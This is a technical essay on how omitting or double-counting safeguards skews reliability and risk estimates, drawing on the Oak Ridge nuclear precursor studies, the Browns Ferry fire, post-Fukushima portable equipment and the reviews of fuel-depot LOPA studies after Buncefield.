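Extending the operating period without adding precursors lowers the estimate automatically, because the number of reactor-years grows. This is hard to defend, because Oak Ridge later found 58 precursors in 1980 and 1981 alone.

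The allowance for later changes isn't relevant to Oak Ridge's estimate of how dangerous the plants were from 1969 to 1979. A repair made in 1980 could make the plants safer only from then on.

### How much of the thirty was omission?

Three Mile Island limits how much of the upper estimate omitted safeguards could explain. Because the accident did damage a core, Oak Ridge set its conditional probability of core damage at 1. One such event in 432 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0023 per reactor-year, about half the upper estimate.

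Multiplying the estimated 0.0045 by 432 gives a total of about 1.94. Three Mile Island contributes 1, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant contributes 0.39, and a 1978 loss of instruments at Rancho Seco contributes 0.25. The other 49 events together contribute about 0.3.

Even if every precursor except Three Mile Island had been harmless, the upper estimate would have fallen only from 0.0045 to 0.0023, a factor of two. (According to Basin and colleagues, INPO still classed 38 of the 52 highest-ranked events as significant.) The estimate could fall by a factor of 30 only if Three Mile Island counted for much less than one accident or the number of reactor-years were enormously larger. So extra credit for equipment and operators in the other 51 events cannot have been the main reason for the thirtyfold difference.

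The changes made after the accidents probably mattered more. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, told the NRC's licensing boards that modifications the agency had required should mitigate about 85 percent of the risk in the Oak Ridge study. Removing 85 percent would lower an estimate by a factor of 6.7. If INPO had allowed the same amount, its other changes together would account for a factor of about 4.5, much less than the full factor of 30. This is only a rough guide, since INPO made its own allowance.

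Minogue found that if the three largest events are excluded, on the assumption that the fixes would prevent them from happening again, the Oak Ridge results are "not inconsistent" with other risk assessments, which averaged about 0.0003 a year. In the breakdown above, the other 49 events give about 0.0007 a year, which is within a factor of three of that average.

### The Browns Ferry fire, with and without the pumps

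Leaving out working safeguards had a much larger effect on the results for some individual events. On March 22, 1975, a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama burned through cables that powered and controlled much of the reactor's cooling equipment. The reactor shut down, but its fuel still needed cooling water.

Oak Ridge assumed that every adequate source of high-pressure water had failed. But one pump, which normally supplied the machinery that moves the control rods, was delivering water throughout the fire and could supply about 100 gallons a minute. According to an NRC calculation that Basin and colleagues cite, about 218 gallons a minute, starting 40 minutes after shutdown, would have kept the core covered.

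The crew could have closed the gap by opening one valve on a test line to raise the pump's output to about 225 gallons a minute, or by connecting similar pumps from the neighboring reactor. They could also have started a shared spare pump, which wouldn't have been enough by itself but would have given them 40 or 50 more minutes for repairs.

Instead of doing any of these, they opened relief valves to lower the pressure so that other pumps could supply the water. Hours later they lost control of those valves for about three and a half hours, but the core stayed covered.

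The two groups gave the remaining safeguards very different failure probabilities:

| Failure, given the fire | Oak Ridge | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water supply is inadequate | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Crew cannot lower the reactor pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water supply fails | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Severe core damage | 0.39 | Less than 0.0036 |

The final figures differ by a factor of more than 100. Changing only the first row, from 1.0 to 0.05, would reduce 0.39 to about 0.02, if enough high-pressure water would have prevented the damage. The omission formula gives the same factor of 20 for a single sequence with $q = 0.05$. The other two rows account for most of the remaining factor of five.

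INPO's 0.05 isn't obviously right either. It covers the surviving pump and also the repairs that workers were attempting on two other systems during the fire. The easiest way to use the pump was to open the valve on the test line, but this is much clearer on paper than it would have been to a crew whose instruments were behaving strangely. The crew didn't use it, and one fire isn't enough evidence to tell whether they would never have thought of it or didn't need it because their first plan was working.

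The case clearly shows that 1.0 was too high, because a pump was running and there were several practical ways to increase the flow.

Even so, the fire made up only a fifth of the upper Oak Ridge estimate. With an apparent share of 0.2 and $q = 0.05$, the backward formula gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.81, so correcting the omission would have lowered the industry-wide figure by 19 percent.

### The review and the reply

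SAI set up a separate team to review the study and the criticism of it. The review was less independent than its title suggests, since other SAI employees had written the study. The reviewers, Basin and colleagues, nonetheless found the system failure probabilities "conservative", meaning too high, and recommended not counting partial failures as complete ones. They considered the estimate of severe core damage a rough indicator of past performance that should not be compared directly with a detailed risk assessment of a particular plant.

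They defended the ranking by saying that the analysts had applied the same method to every event. This is only partly convincing. Their own comparison shows that the order changed a great deal when INPO changed the credit given for safeguards. Rancho Seco dropped from third to 16th, while another event rose from 27th to fifth. The order would have stayed the same if Oak Ridge had overstated the seriousness of every event by the same factor.

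INPO estimated lower probabilities for all but one of the events it reassessed. Basin and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to a systematic difference in judgment between the two groups and did not try to decide which group was right.

The study team answered its critics in February 1983, at a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC. According to the minutes, ACRS (1983), Cottrell attributed the difference in the failure probabilities to credit for repairs. Where Oak Ridge had counted a whole failure, INPO had counted 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01 of one, because it was more confident that operators could reach the equipment and fix it.

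Minarick also told the committee that the total could be three times too high, but for a different reason: the calculation had treated failures as independent when they weren't.

Leaving out working safeguards raised the Oak Ridge total, but the study also missed some precursors, which lowered it. When the team rechecked a tenth of the event reports, they found four more precursors and estimated that the original search had caught about 83 percent. An NRC analyst, whose office had also reviewed the study, pointed out that it had given a low probability to an event at Davis-Besse that closely resembled Three Mile Island. Minarick replied that the plant's report had left out important information.

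### How the later models changed

At a Commission briefing in July 1982 (NRC, *Discussion of ORNL Report*, 1982), Bernero explained that the study had adapted its event trees from the *Reactor Safety Study* because that was the only assessment of much use for the period. He wanted to find out whether trees for individual plants would give better results.

The next report, by Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1980-1981*, moved partway in that direction. The team sent a draft list of precursors to the owners of the affected plants, and more than 80 percent replied. Based on their comments, the team added some events, removed others and included many plant-specific details. The team also adjusted the standard trees for differences between plants, and varied the repair credit to see how much it affected the results.

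Some of the revised failure probabilities ended up closer to INPO's figures than to Oak Ridge's original ones:

| Safeguard | *Reactor Safety Study* | Oak Ridge, 1982 | INPO, 1982 | Oak Ridge, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary feedwater in pressurized-water reactors | 0.000037 | 0.0011 | 0.000215 | 0.00027 |
| Automatic depressurization in boiling-water reactors | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.0067 |

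This doesn't prove that INPO had been right, because the 1984 figures include two more years of data and part of the change could come from better performance rather than better accounting. The averages also cover plants that differ widely. An earlier NRC study had found that auxiliary feedwater reliability varied by a factor of up to 100, far more than the fivefold gap between Oak Ridge and INPO.

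When Cottrell and colleagues recalculated the 1969–1979 events with the newer method, they got a total of 0.0023 a year, half the original upper estimate and well within the original range. For 1980 and 1981 they got 0.00016, about 14 times lower. Since they calculated both figures the same way, the drop can't come from more generous credit. The later precursors were less serious, though they warned that the figures were too uncertain to indicate more than a downward trend.

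Even so, about 47 percent of the 1980–1981 estimate for pressurized-water reactors came from sequences that didn't easily fit the standard trees. The NRC later made review by plant owners routine, sending each owner the relevant sections of its draft analysis of events from 1982 and 1983. It now keeps a separate risk model for each plant.

### Portable equipment after Fukushima

A similar question came up after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami left most of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan without power and three reactor cores melted. The NRC ordered US plants to prepare for a long loss of power. The industry responded with FLEX, a program that includes portable pumps, generators and hoses that crews bring in when the installed equipment fails.

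Owners want credit for portable equipment in their risk estimates. The NRC allows this but expects them to justify their estimates of how likely the equipment is to fail and how likely the crew is to not connect it in time. Failure records for installed pumps and generators are a poor substitute for records of portable ones, which are in storage most of the time and appear to fail more often in industry data. The crew also has to recognize early that the power will be out for a long time, then move and connect the equipment, possibly after a storm or flood.

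The station blackout example from the previous section shows how much this could matter. The core uncovers after one hour if the turbine-driven pump fails at the start, but the crew has about twelve hours if the pump works. Suppose the crew can't connect portable equipment within one hour but might manage it within twelve. The failure probabilities in the first column are again only illustrations.

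| Chance that portable equipment fails in the longer blackout | Core damage per year, pump fails at once | Core damage per year, pump works at first | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no credit) | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.3 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.05 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the portable equipment's true failure probability is 0.3, leaving the equipment out makes the total 2.2 times too high, while assuming a probability of 0.05 makes it 1.8 times too low. The errors are about the same size, so using 0.05 without good evidence wouldn't improve the estimate much, and it would understate the risk, which is the more dangerous error.

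Leaving out the safeguard also changes which problem looks most urgent. Without it, 79 percent of the risk comes from blackouts in which the turbine-driven pump works at first, so the owner might look for longer-lasting batteries. When the model includes the safeguard with a failure probability of 0.05, 84 percent of the risk comes from blackouts in which the pump fails at once, and the owner would do better to make the pump more reliable.

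The Duane Arnold plant in Iowa came close to a blackout on August 10, 2020, when a windstorm cut off all its outside power. The reactor shut down, and emergency diesel generators powered the safety equipment until grid power returned the next day. The NRC's precursor program, the descendant of the Oak Ridge study, estimated the conditional probability of core damage at about 8 × 10⁻⁴.

The program classes an event as a significant precursor at 10⁻³, so Duane Arnold fell just below the threshold. An omission that raised the estimate by a quarter would have made it a significant precursor. When a result is this close to the threshold, crediting a single safeguard, portable or installed, can change how the regulator classifies the event.

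### Is leaving a safeguard out harmlessly cautious?

The usual defense of omission is that it errs on the safe side. For a simple pass-or-fail decision, this is a good argument.

Omitting a working safeguard causes problems when someone uses the model to decide what to fix. In the earlier example, a sequence makes up 20 percent of the true risk, and the model omits a safeguard with a failure probability of 0.05. The owner can afford either an improvement that would halve the risk from that sequence or one that would halve all the other risk.

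| Improvement | True reduction in risk | Reduction according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the sequence with the missing safeguard | 10 percent | 42 percent |
| Halve all the other sequences | 40 percent | 8 percent |

The owner would choose the first improvement and get a quarter of the benefit the second would have provided. Although the estimate is cautious, the decision based on it would leave the plant more dangerous than necessary.

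Leaving a safeguard out of the model also hides its value. In their 1984 report, Cottrell and colleagues ranked safety functions by how much the risk would rise without them. An omitted safeguard scores zero on this measure, however much it helps in reality. If the owner stopped maintaining it, the estimated risk wouldn't change.

Crediting safeguards unevenly also distorts comparisons, as in the earlier example of the inspector's faulty pump. This was one problem with comparing the Oak Ridge figure with estimates from detailed plant studies, which included much more of the equipment.

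Even so, an analyst should not count every safeguard somebody proposes. INPO wanted more credit for operators' ability to improvise, and operators did sometimes recover from a bad situation, as at Browns Ferry. But Minarick and Kukielka found human error in 38 percent of the significant precursors. According to Minogue, the Three Mile Island accident involved an operator error of commission, meaning a harmful action rather than a failure to act. He added that risk models handled such errors poorly. A model that credits operators for improvised repairs but leaves out their harmful actions will make the plant look safer than it is.

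Keeping a safeguard in the model with a failure probability no lower than the evidence supports is often better than giving it full credit or none. Suppose a crew has successfully connected a portable pump in all of ten realistic drills. If the drills are independent, a failure probability as high as 0.26 would still produce ten successes in a row about 5 percent of the time. Ten successes are therefore too few to claim a failure probability of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. That would take about 60 drills without a failure, in conditions like those on the branch.

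Until then, using 0.26 would give the pump some credit, and rerunning the model with 1 and then 0.05 would show whether the disagreement matters. If the same improvement is best in all three runs, the owner can go ahead with it without settling the disagreement. If not, more drills may be worth paying for before any new equipment.

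## What happens when one safeguard is counted twice

An analyst who counts a safeguard twice multiplies the frequency of an accident sequence by $q^2$ instead of $q$, where $q$ is the probability that the safeguard fails. The accident requires only one failure of the safeguard, so the estimated frequency is too low by a factor of $1/q$. For example, if a relief valve fails one time in a hundred, counting it twice makes the sequence look a hundred times rarer than it is.

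The estimated total falls too. If the sequence's true share of the total is $s$, the estimate is the true total times $1 - s(1 - q)$, which has the same form as the correction for an omitted safeguard.

Suppose the sequence makes up 90 percent of the risk and $q$ is 0.01. Double-counting the safeguard then reduces the estimated total to 11 percent of the true one, and the sequence appears to contribute only 8 percent of that estimate. Double-counting is harder to catch than omitting a safeguard because it moves the sequence down the list of contributors, where few people look, rather than up the list, where somebody is likely to question it.

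### Five forms of double-counting

Some of the best-documented cases come from British fuel depots. In December 2005 a gasoline tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapor exploded. A task group of industry and regulators later suggested using layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable a depot's overfill protection had to be, and companies sent their studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The Health and Safety Laboratory reviewed 15 of these studies for HSE, and Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) report the results, without naming the companies, in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*.

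A calculation can count the same device twice under different names. For a depot that received gasoline by ship, analysts estimated how often a delivery would overfill a tank. That estimate already accounted for one operator monitoring the transfer and another watching the level gauge. The analysts then credited the gauge's high-level alarm as a separate protection layer. All three safeguards rely on the same gauge, so if it sticks, both operators see the wrong level and the alarm doesn't sound.

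Splitting one trip into two has the same effect. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, describe a trip with two sensors, two valves and a single logic unit that connects them. Some companies count it as two trips, each with one sensor and one valve. Suppose each sensor and valve fails with probability 0.02 and the logic unit with probability 0.01. Each of the two trips then has a failure probability of about 0.05, and multiplying gives 0.0025 for the pair. But the real trip fails whenever the logic unit does, so its failure probability is at least 0.01.

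Analysts also count an alarm and the operator who answers it as two layers. The alarm can't stop the pump, and the operator doesn't know to stop it without the alarm, so together they make one safeguard. If each fails one time in ten, counting them separately gives a reduction factor of 100, but the correct factor is only about five.

A safeguard may depend on the same equipment whose failure started the accident. One company listed failure of its tank gauging system as an initiating event, with a frequency of 0.5 per year, and then credited the alarms operated by that system with a failure probability of 0.3. The alarms fail when the gauging system does, so their failure probability for this initiating event should be 1.

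If the initiating frequency comes from past records, it may already reflect the safeguard. Suppose operators choose the wrong valve 20 times a year, a colleague catches 18 of the mistakes, and the site's log contains only the two that got through. An analyst who multiplies the logged two a year by 0.1 for the colleague's check gets 0.2 a year, which is ten times too low. Chambers and Pearson (2011) warn in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application* that existing precautions have already lowered historical rates of human error, so an analyst can't use the same precautions to lower them again.

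The same reduction can also appear both as a layer and as a conditional modifier, which is a factor for the circumstances that turn a release into harm, such as the chance that the vapor ignites or that somebody is nearby. Many analysts included the chance that an operator would notice the overflow among their modifiers. Noticing and stopping an overflow is a safeguard, and if the same operator also answers the alarms, the analyst may have counted that person twice. The company with the faulty gauge credit also claimed a factor of five for staff training and a factor of two for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. It had separately credited operators for responding to alarms, which is partly what the training is for.

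Modifiers can also overlap with each other. At one depot, analysts put the chance of somebody being in the danger area at 0.1 because few people worked there, then put the chance of a fatal injury at 0.1 for the same reason. The injury figure should assume that somebody is in the area. If that figure were 1, the two modifiers would reduce the estimate by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

### Detection and response form a chain

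Let $a$ be the probability that an alarm fails to sound and $b$ the probability that the operator, having heard it, fails to stop the pump. The pair works only if both do their part, which has probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The probability that the pair fails is therefore

$$1 - (1-a)(1-b) = a + (1-a)b.$$

The alarm and the operator fail to stop the overflow if the alarm fails, or if it works and the operator doesn't respond properly. The product of their failure probabilities, $ab$, would be the right answer only if each could stop the overflow alone. If both probabilities are 0.1, the pair fails with probability 0.19, 19 times the 0.01 that multiplying gives.

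In the overflowing tank example, the alarm and operator had a combined failure probability of 0.1. If they are equally reliable, each can fail only about 5 percent of the time, which is a demanding standard for an operator with other work to do.

The analysts at two depots correctly used 0.19 as the probability that an alarm or its operator fails, given a 0.1 chance of failure for each. Each depot had two such alarms, so the analysts multiplied 0.19 by 0.19 and got 0.036. At one depot, however, the same operator answered both alarms. If an operator who misses one alarm would also miss the other, the two layers fail together with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.109, which is about three times the original figure.

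The chain usually has more than these two links. Chambers and colleagues found that analysts often left out the valve that the operator has to close. For deliveries by ship, the analysts also left out the radio call to the ship and the ship's own pumps.

A relief valve can also be disabled by a closed isolation valve next to it. According to Bridges and colleagues, several companies found that their relief valves failed between 0.1 and 2 percent of the time, but that workers had left the isolation valve closed between 1 and 4 percent of the time, despite a tag meant to keep it open. If the relief valve fails with probability 0.01 and the isolation valve is closed with probability 0.03, the combined failure probability is about 0.04. The committee behind a 2015 industry handbook decided to assign such relief valves a failure probability of 0.1 until the site had better evidence or a more reliable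 way to keep the path open.

Multiplying failure probabilities is correct for the parts of a chain that have backups. At one depot, a supervisor who checked the tank every hour could notice that the gauge was wrong. The gauge failed with probability 0.0172 and the supervisor failed to notice with probability 0.021, so both happened with probability 0.00036. The analysts then added 0.0782 for a supervisor who noticed but didn't act, and 0.00016 for a failed phone call to the pipeline operator. The total was 0.0787, nearly all of it from the failure to act, so a better gauge would hardly have reduced it.

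### The tank with a shared sensor

The original estimate for the tank was 0.0001 overflows a year, the product of 0.1 for the level control, 0.1 for the alarm and operator, and 0.01 for the automatic trip.

Now suppose that 40 percent of the control failures are sensor faults, and that the alarm uses the same sensor. When the sensor reads too low, the pump keeps running and the alarm doesn't sound. In the other 60 percent of cases, the alarm and operator still fail with probability 0.1. The overflow frequency is

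$$0.1 \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1) \times 0.01 = 0.00046 \text{ a year,}$$

or 4.6 times the original estimate.

Sensor faults cause 0.0004 of these overflows and everything else causes 0.00006, so the shared sensor causes 87 percent of them. If the owner trained the operators and halved the failures of the alarm and operator in the remaining cases, the total would fall by only about 7 percent. A separate sensor for the alarm would bring the total back to 0.0001, if the two sensors failed independently.

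More generally, let $c$ be the fraction of initiating failures that also disable the safeguard, and let $p$ be the safeguard's failure probability in the other cases. The true frequency is higher than the simple product by a factor of

$$(1-c) + \frac{c}{p}.$$

| Share of initiating failures that disable the safeguard | Error if the safeguard otherwise fails 10 percent of the time | Error if it otherwise fails 1 percent of the time |
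|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.1 times too low | 2 times too low |
| 10 percent | 1.9 times too low | 11 times too low |
| 40 percent | 4.6 times too low | 41 times too low |

A shared part distorts the estimate more when the safeguard is otherwise very reliable. An analyst can ignore the shared part only if the overlap $c$ is much smaller than the safeguard's failure probability $p$. For a safeguard that fails one time in a hundred, even a 1 percent overlap doubles the accident frequency.

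If the automatic trip also uses the sensor, a sensor fault leads directly to an overflow. The overflow frequency then rises to about 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years, compared with one in 10,000 years in the original calculation.

### Limits on credit for the control system

LOPA has rules that prevent much of this double-counting, even when the analyst doesn't know how often a shared part fails. Several come from IEC 61511, the international standard for instrumented safety systems at process plants. The current version of Part 1 is the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment, which IEC (2026) included in the collection it published in February.

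The rules concern the basic control system, the sensors, computers and valves that keep a plant running normally. Companies don't usually design it to the standard, so an analyst has to observe these limits:

- The control system can't have fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour as an initiating event, which is about 0.09 a year.
- Each protective function in the control system can earn a reduction factor of ten at most.
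- If a control system failure starts the accident, no more than one of its protective functions can count.
- If something else starts the accident, no more than two can count.

A function that meets these limits must still be independent enough to justify the credit it is given. The guidance in IEC 61511-2 explains that the failure rate is limited because, without the standard's management procedures, a company can't be confident that it has kept design and programming errors rare enough to claim a lower rate.

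Ed Marszal, who serves on the corresponding US standards committee, illustrates the rules with an industrial heater in a 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. The heater warms liquid flowing through tubes, which can burst if the flow stops. The control system has two protective functions. One cuts the flame to a minimum when the flow is low, and the other sounds an alarm when the tubes get too hot, so that an operator can act.

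The alarm and the function that cuts the flame can both count if a pump failure stops the flow, but only one can count if the flow control fails. In practice it would have to be the alarm, because the function that cuts the flame normally uses the same flow sensor as the faulty control. With 0.1 initiating failures of each kind a year and a tenfold reduction for each function counted, an estimated 0.001 tubes a year burst after a pump failure and 0.01 after a control failure.

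The limits apply to the whole control function, so an analyst can't avoid them by considering one component at a time. Chambers and Pearson give an example with a sensor that has 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, a logic unit that has 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and a valve that has 5 × 10⁻⁶. Each rate is lower than the limit allows, but they add up to exactly 10⁻⁵. In one of the depot studies, the analysts used a radar gauge's failure rate of once in 112 years for the whole measuring system. The reviewers thought this rate probably covered only the gauge.

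Engineers disagree about how much two functions may share and still be counted separately. Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* call the stricter, default method Approach A and the looser one Approach B. Approach B lets an analyst count more than one function of the same control system if their components are independent, the logic unit's reliability is well documented, and access controls limit human error.

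Even for two functions, Bridges and colleagues want separate sensors, processors, input and output cards, and valves, so that the functions share only the backplane, the board that connects the cards. Marszal also wants most of these parts to be separate but allows a shared processor. He says that the standards committee considered a limit of one function too restrictive, and that his own fault trees show why two are acceptable and three aren't.

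Some illustrative numbers show his reasoning. Suppose the shared processor fails with probability 0.002 and the rest of each function fails with probability 0.08. All the functions fail together with these probabilities:

- two functions: 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.08², or about 0.0084
- three functions: 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.08³, or about 0.0025

Two functions reduce the accident frequency by a factor of about 120, which supports the claimed factor of 100. Three reduce it by a factor of about 400, far less than the 1,000 an analyst would get by claiming a factor of ten for each. Adding more functions could never raise the factor above 500, because the processor would still fail one time in 500.

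A spare processor on standby may not solve this problem. It takes over only if the system detects that the main one has failed, and the two also share parts such as the backplane. Under IEC 61511, an analyst can't treat such a backup as independent.

A company may count two functions, but the standard's guidance calls for a numerical analysis of the control system before the company claims credit for the second. This analysis goes well beyond ordinary LOPA and covers the hardware, software, communications, power supplies and operator displays, among other things.

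### The Buncefield reviews

Chambers and colleagues collected figures from all 15 depot studies and examined seven in detail. They accepted each company's description of its site without checking it against the equipment, so they could find only contradictions and unsupported claims. At 11 of the sites, both main protection layers depended on an operator answering an alarm. The other four had one layer that depended on an operator and one automatic trip.

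The results varied enormously:

| Figure used or calculated | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All initiating events, per year | 0.000235 | 11.8 | 50,000 |
| Combined failure probability of the layers | 0.001 | 0.19 | 190 |
| Combined conditional modifiers | 0.00039 | 0.068 | 170 |
| Final accident frequency, per year | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 100,000 |

(The highest final frequency excludes one study whose listed figure was higher with the safeguards than without them, which can't be right.)

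Some of this variation was real, because the depots handled different fuels and received different numbers of deliveries. But most of the difference in initiating events between the two extreme studies came from how the analysts treated human error.

In the study with the lowest total, the analysts estimated how often a tank would have less room than expected. They multiplied a 0.001 chance that a contractor measured the tank wrongly by a 0.001 chance that an operator made a mistake when checking the gauge and calculating the space, which gave one error per million deliveries. In the study with the highest total, the analysts used a formal method for estimating human error and put the chance of miscalculating the space at 0.048 per delivery, or 9.2 mistakes a year for 192 deliveries.

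The two figures differ by a factor of 48,000 for much the same kind of mistake. The reviewers thought the low total was unrealistic, partly because the two checks might not be independent. They also suspected that the analysts in the other study had been too cautious.

At the depot where two operators and an alarm relied on one gauge, the analysts multiplied the probabilities of the separate steps. They calculated that a ship would bring too much fuel and overfill a particular tank once in 300 million years, even before they credited any protection layer. They should have rechecked their assumptions when they got such a low figure.

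Analysts also took many human error probabilities from a table in IEC 61511 without showing that the values suited the site. According to Chambers and Pearson, HSE's specialists regard 0.001 as a very low operator error rate that needs strong evidence.

Chambers and colleagues found that many analysts hadn't shown that their layers were independent. Often the same level sensor or control computer served more than one layer, and the people running a transfer commonly had to answer the alarms as well. One depot had two alarms that shared a computer, and its target was 10⁻⁶ accidents a year:

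| Credit for the safeguards | Estimated accidents per year | Further reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both alarm layers count | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 times |
| Only the gauge alarm layer counts | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 380 times |
| Reviewers' more realistic values | 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 8,000 times |

The result differed by a factor of about 40 depending on whether the second alarm was counted. The increase in the last row also reflects changes to the conditional modifiers, so double-counting explains only part of it. The consultant who did the study had recommended replacing the existing overfill protection with a more reliable trip, so the company had not relied on the most favorable figure.

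In 11 of the 15 studies, the analysts recommended a new or replacement safety system despite the flaws in their calculations, and the reviewers thought this was sensible. Three studies were more concerning because the analysts concluded that the existing protection was good enough. One of these had a final frequency of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, or about one accident in 50 million years, and the reviewers wanted a detailed check of its initiating frequency before anyone relied on that conclusion. Only one of the 15 studies included a sensitivity analysis to show how much the result depended on uncertain numbers.

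HSE and other regulators repeated the exercise after new guidance came out in December 2009, asking for studies from the 50 UK sites with tanks of this type. Chambers and Pearson found that some analysts gave better evidence for their figures, but the same kinds of double-counting remained. Some analysts still credited a gauge's alarm after the gauge had failed, or used low staffing to justify two different modifiers.

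In one of the newer studies, an operator read the gauge and a second operator confirmed the reading by measuring the tank directly. The analysts gave each an error probability of one in 1,000 and multiplied them to get one in a million. HSE's specialists objected that people who work together are unlikely to make mistakes independently. If the second operator missed even one in ten of the first operator's errors, the combined probability would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

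The new guidance allows credit for a second check only if the written procedure requires it, the check is independent and effective, and the site keeps records that an auditor can inspect. Many of the checks that companies had credited didn't meet these conditions. The companies had listed everyone who took part in their studies, and none of the lists included a specialist in human error. Chambers and Pearson don't say how many studies contained each mistake, so we can't tell from their paper whether double-counting had become less common.

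### What the originators see in 2026

Bridges and Dowell helped develop LOPA and were principal writers of its first textbook, published in 2001. They now work for a consultancy that performs these studies, and their 2026 paper draws on that experience rather than a counted sample. They think companies still break the independence rule, but rarely on purpose.

Under their rule for people, an analyst can't count the same work group, such as one operating shift, more than once in a scenario, even by naming a different member each time. The depot reviewers had been willing to accept two operators in two layers if the company could show that they were independent.

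Bridges and colleagues also describe a less obvious way to count conditional modifiers twice. When a company ranks accidents by the harm to people, the analyst needs modifiers for ignition and for someone being present. But some companies rank accidents by the size and condition of the release, using severity categories that already allow for those chances. If an analyst there multiplies by 0.1 for ignition and again by 0.1 for someone being present, the estimate is a hundred times too low. Bridges and colleagues have seen analysts add such factors after finding that the original result missed the company's target.

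Ignoring the weather's effect on a safeguard can lead to a similar mistake. Suppose an electric heater keeps a water pipe in Houston from freezing and loses power once a year. Freezing weather occurs about 2 percent of the time, so multiplying the two figures gives 0.02 frozen pipes a year. But freezing weather also causes power failures. If it caused all of them, the pipe could freeze once a year, 50 times as often as estimated.

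The same problem arises with a chemical reaction that is dangerous for only two hours of each batch. If the cooling fails earlier and nobody notices, it will still not be working when the dangerous phase begins. An analyst can therefore leave out earlier failures only if the crew confirms that the cooling works before that phase.

Bridges and colleagues say almost everyone uses these timing and weather factors incorrectly, and they recommend leaving them and the conditional modifiers out of LOPA. That would prevent the double-counting but also discard information. Few fuel leaks are certain to ignite, so a model that assumes ignition will overstate some risks.

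They also consider any calculated risk below 10⁻⁴ a year meaningless, because errors by the same operating and maintenance staff are likely to outweigh everything else at that level. As evidence, they cite eight reactor meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, roughly 1,000 times the predicted rate of one in a million. The *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated a higher rate, one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but the eight meltdowns still exceed it by a factor of about 18. Even this smaller gap is a good reason to distrust a depot's claim of one accident in 50 million years.

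### False gaps and partial credit

Strict rules against double-counting can exclude a safeguard that would often work. The estimated risk may then exceed the target even though the plant meets it, and the company has to close a gap that doesn't exist. Bridges and colleagues set strict rules themselves, but they think the industry tends to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it doesn't need. Unnecessary systems can also shut a plant down by mistake, and restarting it carries its own risk.

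Suppose the owner of the tank with the shared sensor sets a target of no more than 0.0005 overflows a year. A strict LOPA analyst gives the alarm no credit because it shares a sensor with the level control. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 overflows a year, so the owner needs another safeguard. Giving the alarm full credit would lower the estimate to 0.0001 a year, which easily meets the target but is wrong.

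A fault tree can give the alarm the credit it has earned. It has two minimal cut sets:

- a sensor fault and a failed trip: 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 a year
- another control fault, a failed alarm or operator response, and a failed trip: 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00006 a year

The total is 0.00046, just below the target. The alarm and operator reduce the overflow frequency by a factor of about 2.2, compared with a factor of ten under full credit and no reduction under strict exclusion.

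Bridges and colleagues accept this solution. They say that when the layers aren't independent, the analyst can't use LOPA and needs an event tree or a fault tree. IEC 61511 also requires a numerical analysis of shared causes when safety instruments have to reduce a risk by a factor of more than 10,000. So a company can still claim partial credit under the strict rule, but it has to do more work to justify it.

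The extra work may not show whether the tank meets its target. The tank passes only if sensor faults cause less than about 44 percent of the control failures. Suppose the 40 percent came from ten recorded failures, four of them caused by sensor faults. With so few records, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, which gives between 0.0002 and 0.0008 overflows a year, a range that includes the target. At 0.1 failures a year, one tank would take about a century to produce ten records, so the owner would have to use data from similar tanks.

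Even this rough fault tree rules out both 0.0001 and 0.001 if the other figures are right. It also shows the owner that the shared sensor matters more than the operator's training. Fitting the alarm with its own sensor might cost less than collecting enough data to support the 40 percent figure. With separate sensors, the estimate would return to 0.0001, unless a problem such as a blocked connection or a calibration mistake disabled both together.

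## Separate safeguards that fail together

Safeguards can fail together even when they share no parts. Giving the tank's alarm its own sensor removes the shared part, but a technician could still miscalibrate both sensors on the same afternoon.

Analysts treat three kinds of dependence differently:

- **Shared support systems.** If two pumps need the same power supply, the analyst puts that supply in both fault trees.
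- **Common-cause failures.** A design flaw, a maintenance mistake or a hot room can disable several safeguards at once. The analyst usually can't draw every such cause in the tree, so estimates from records how often shared failures happen.
- **Dependence between human actions.** An operator who has misread the situation once is more likely to get the next step wrong. The analyst raises the probability of the second error.

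Modelling the shared cause explicitly is better where possible, because the owner can then see from the tree what to fix. But an analyst who also uses records of shared failures has to avoid counting the same failures twice. For example, if the records include pump failures caused by lost power and the tree already contains the power supply, the estimate will be too high.

### The beta factor

The simplest model of common-cause failures has one extra parameter, β, the fraction of a safeguard's failures that also disable its twin. If each safeguard fails with total probability $p$, then

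$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2.$$

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. For two trips that each fail with probability 0.01 and share 10 percent of their failures, this gives

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.00108.$$

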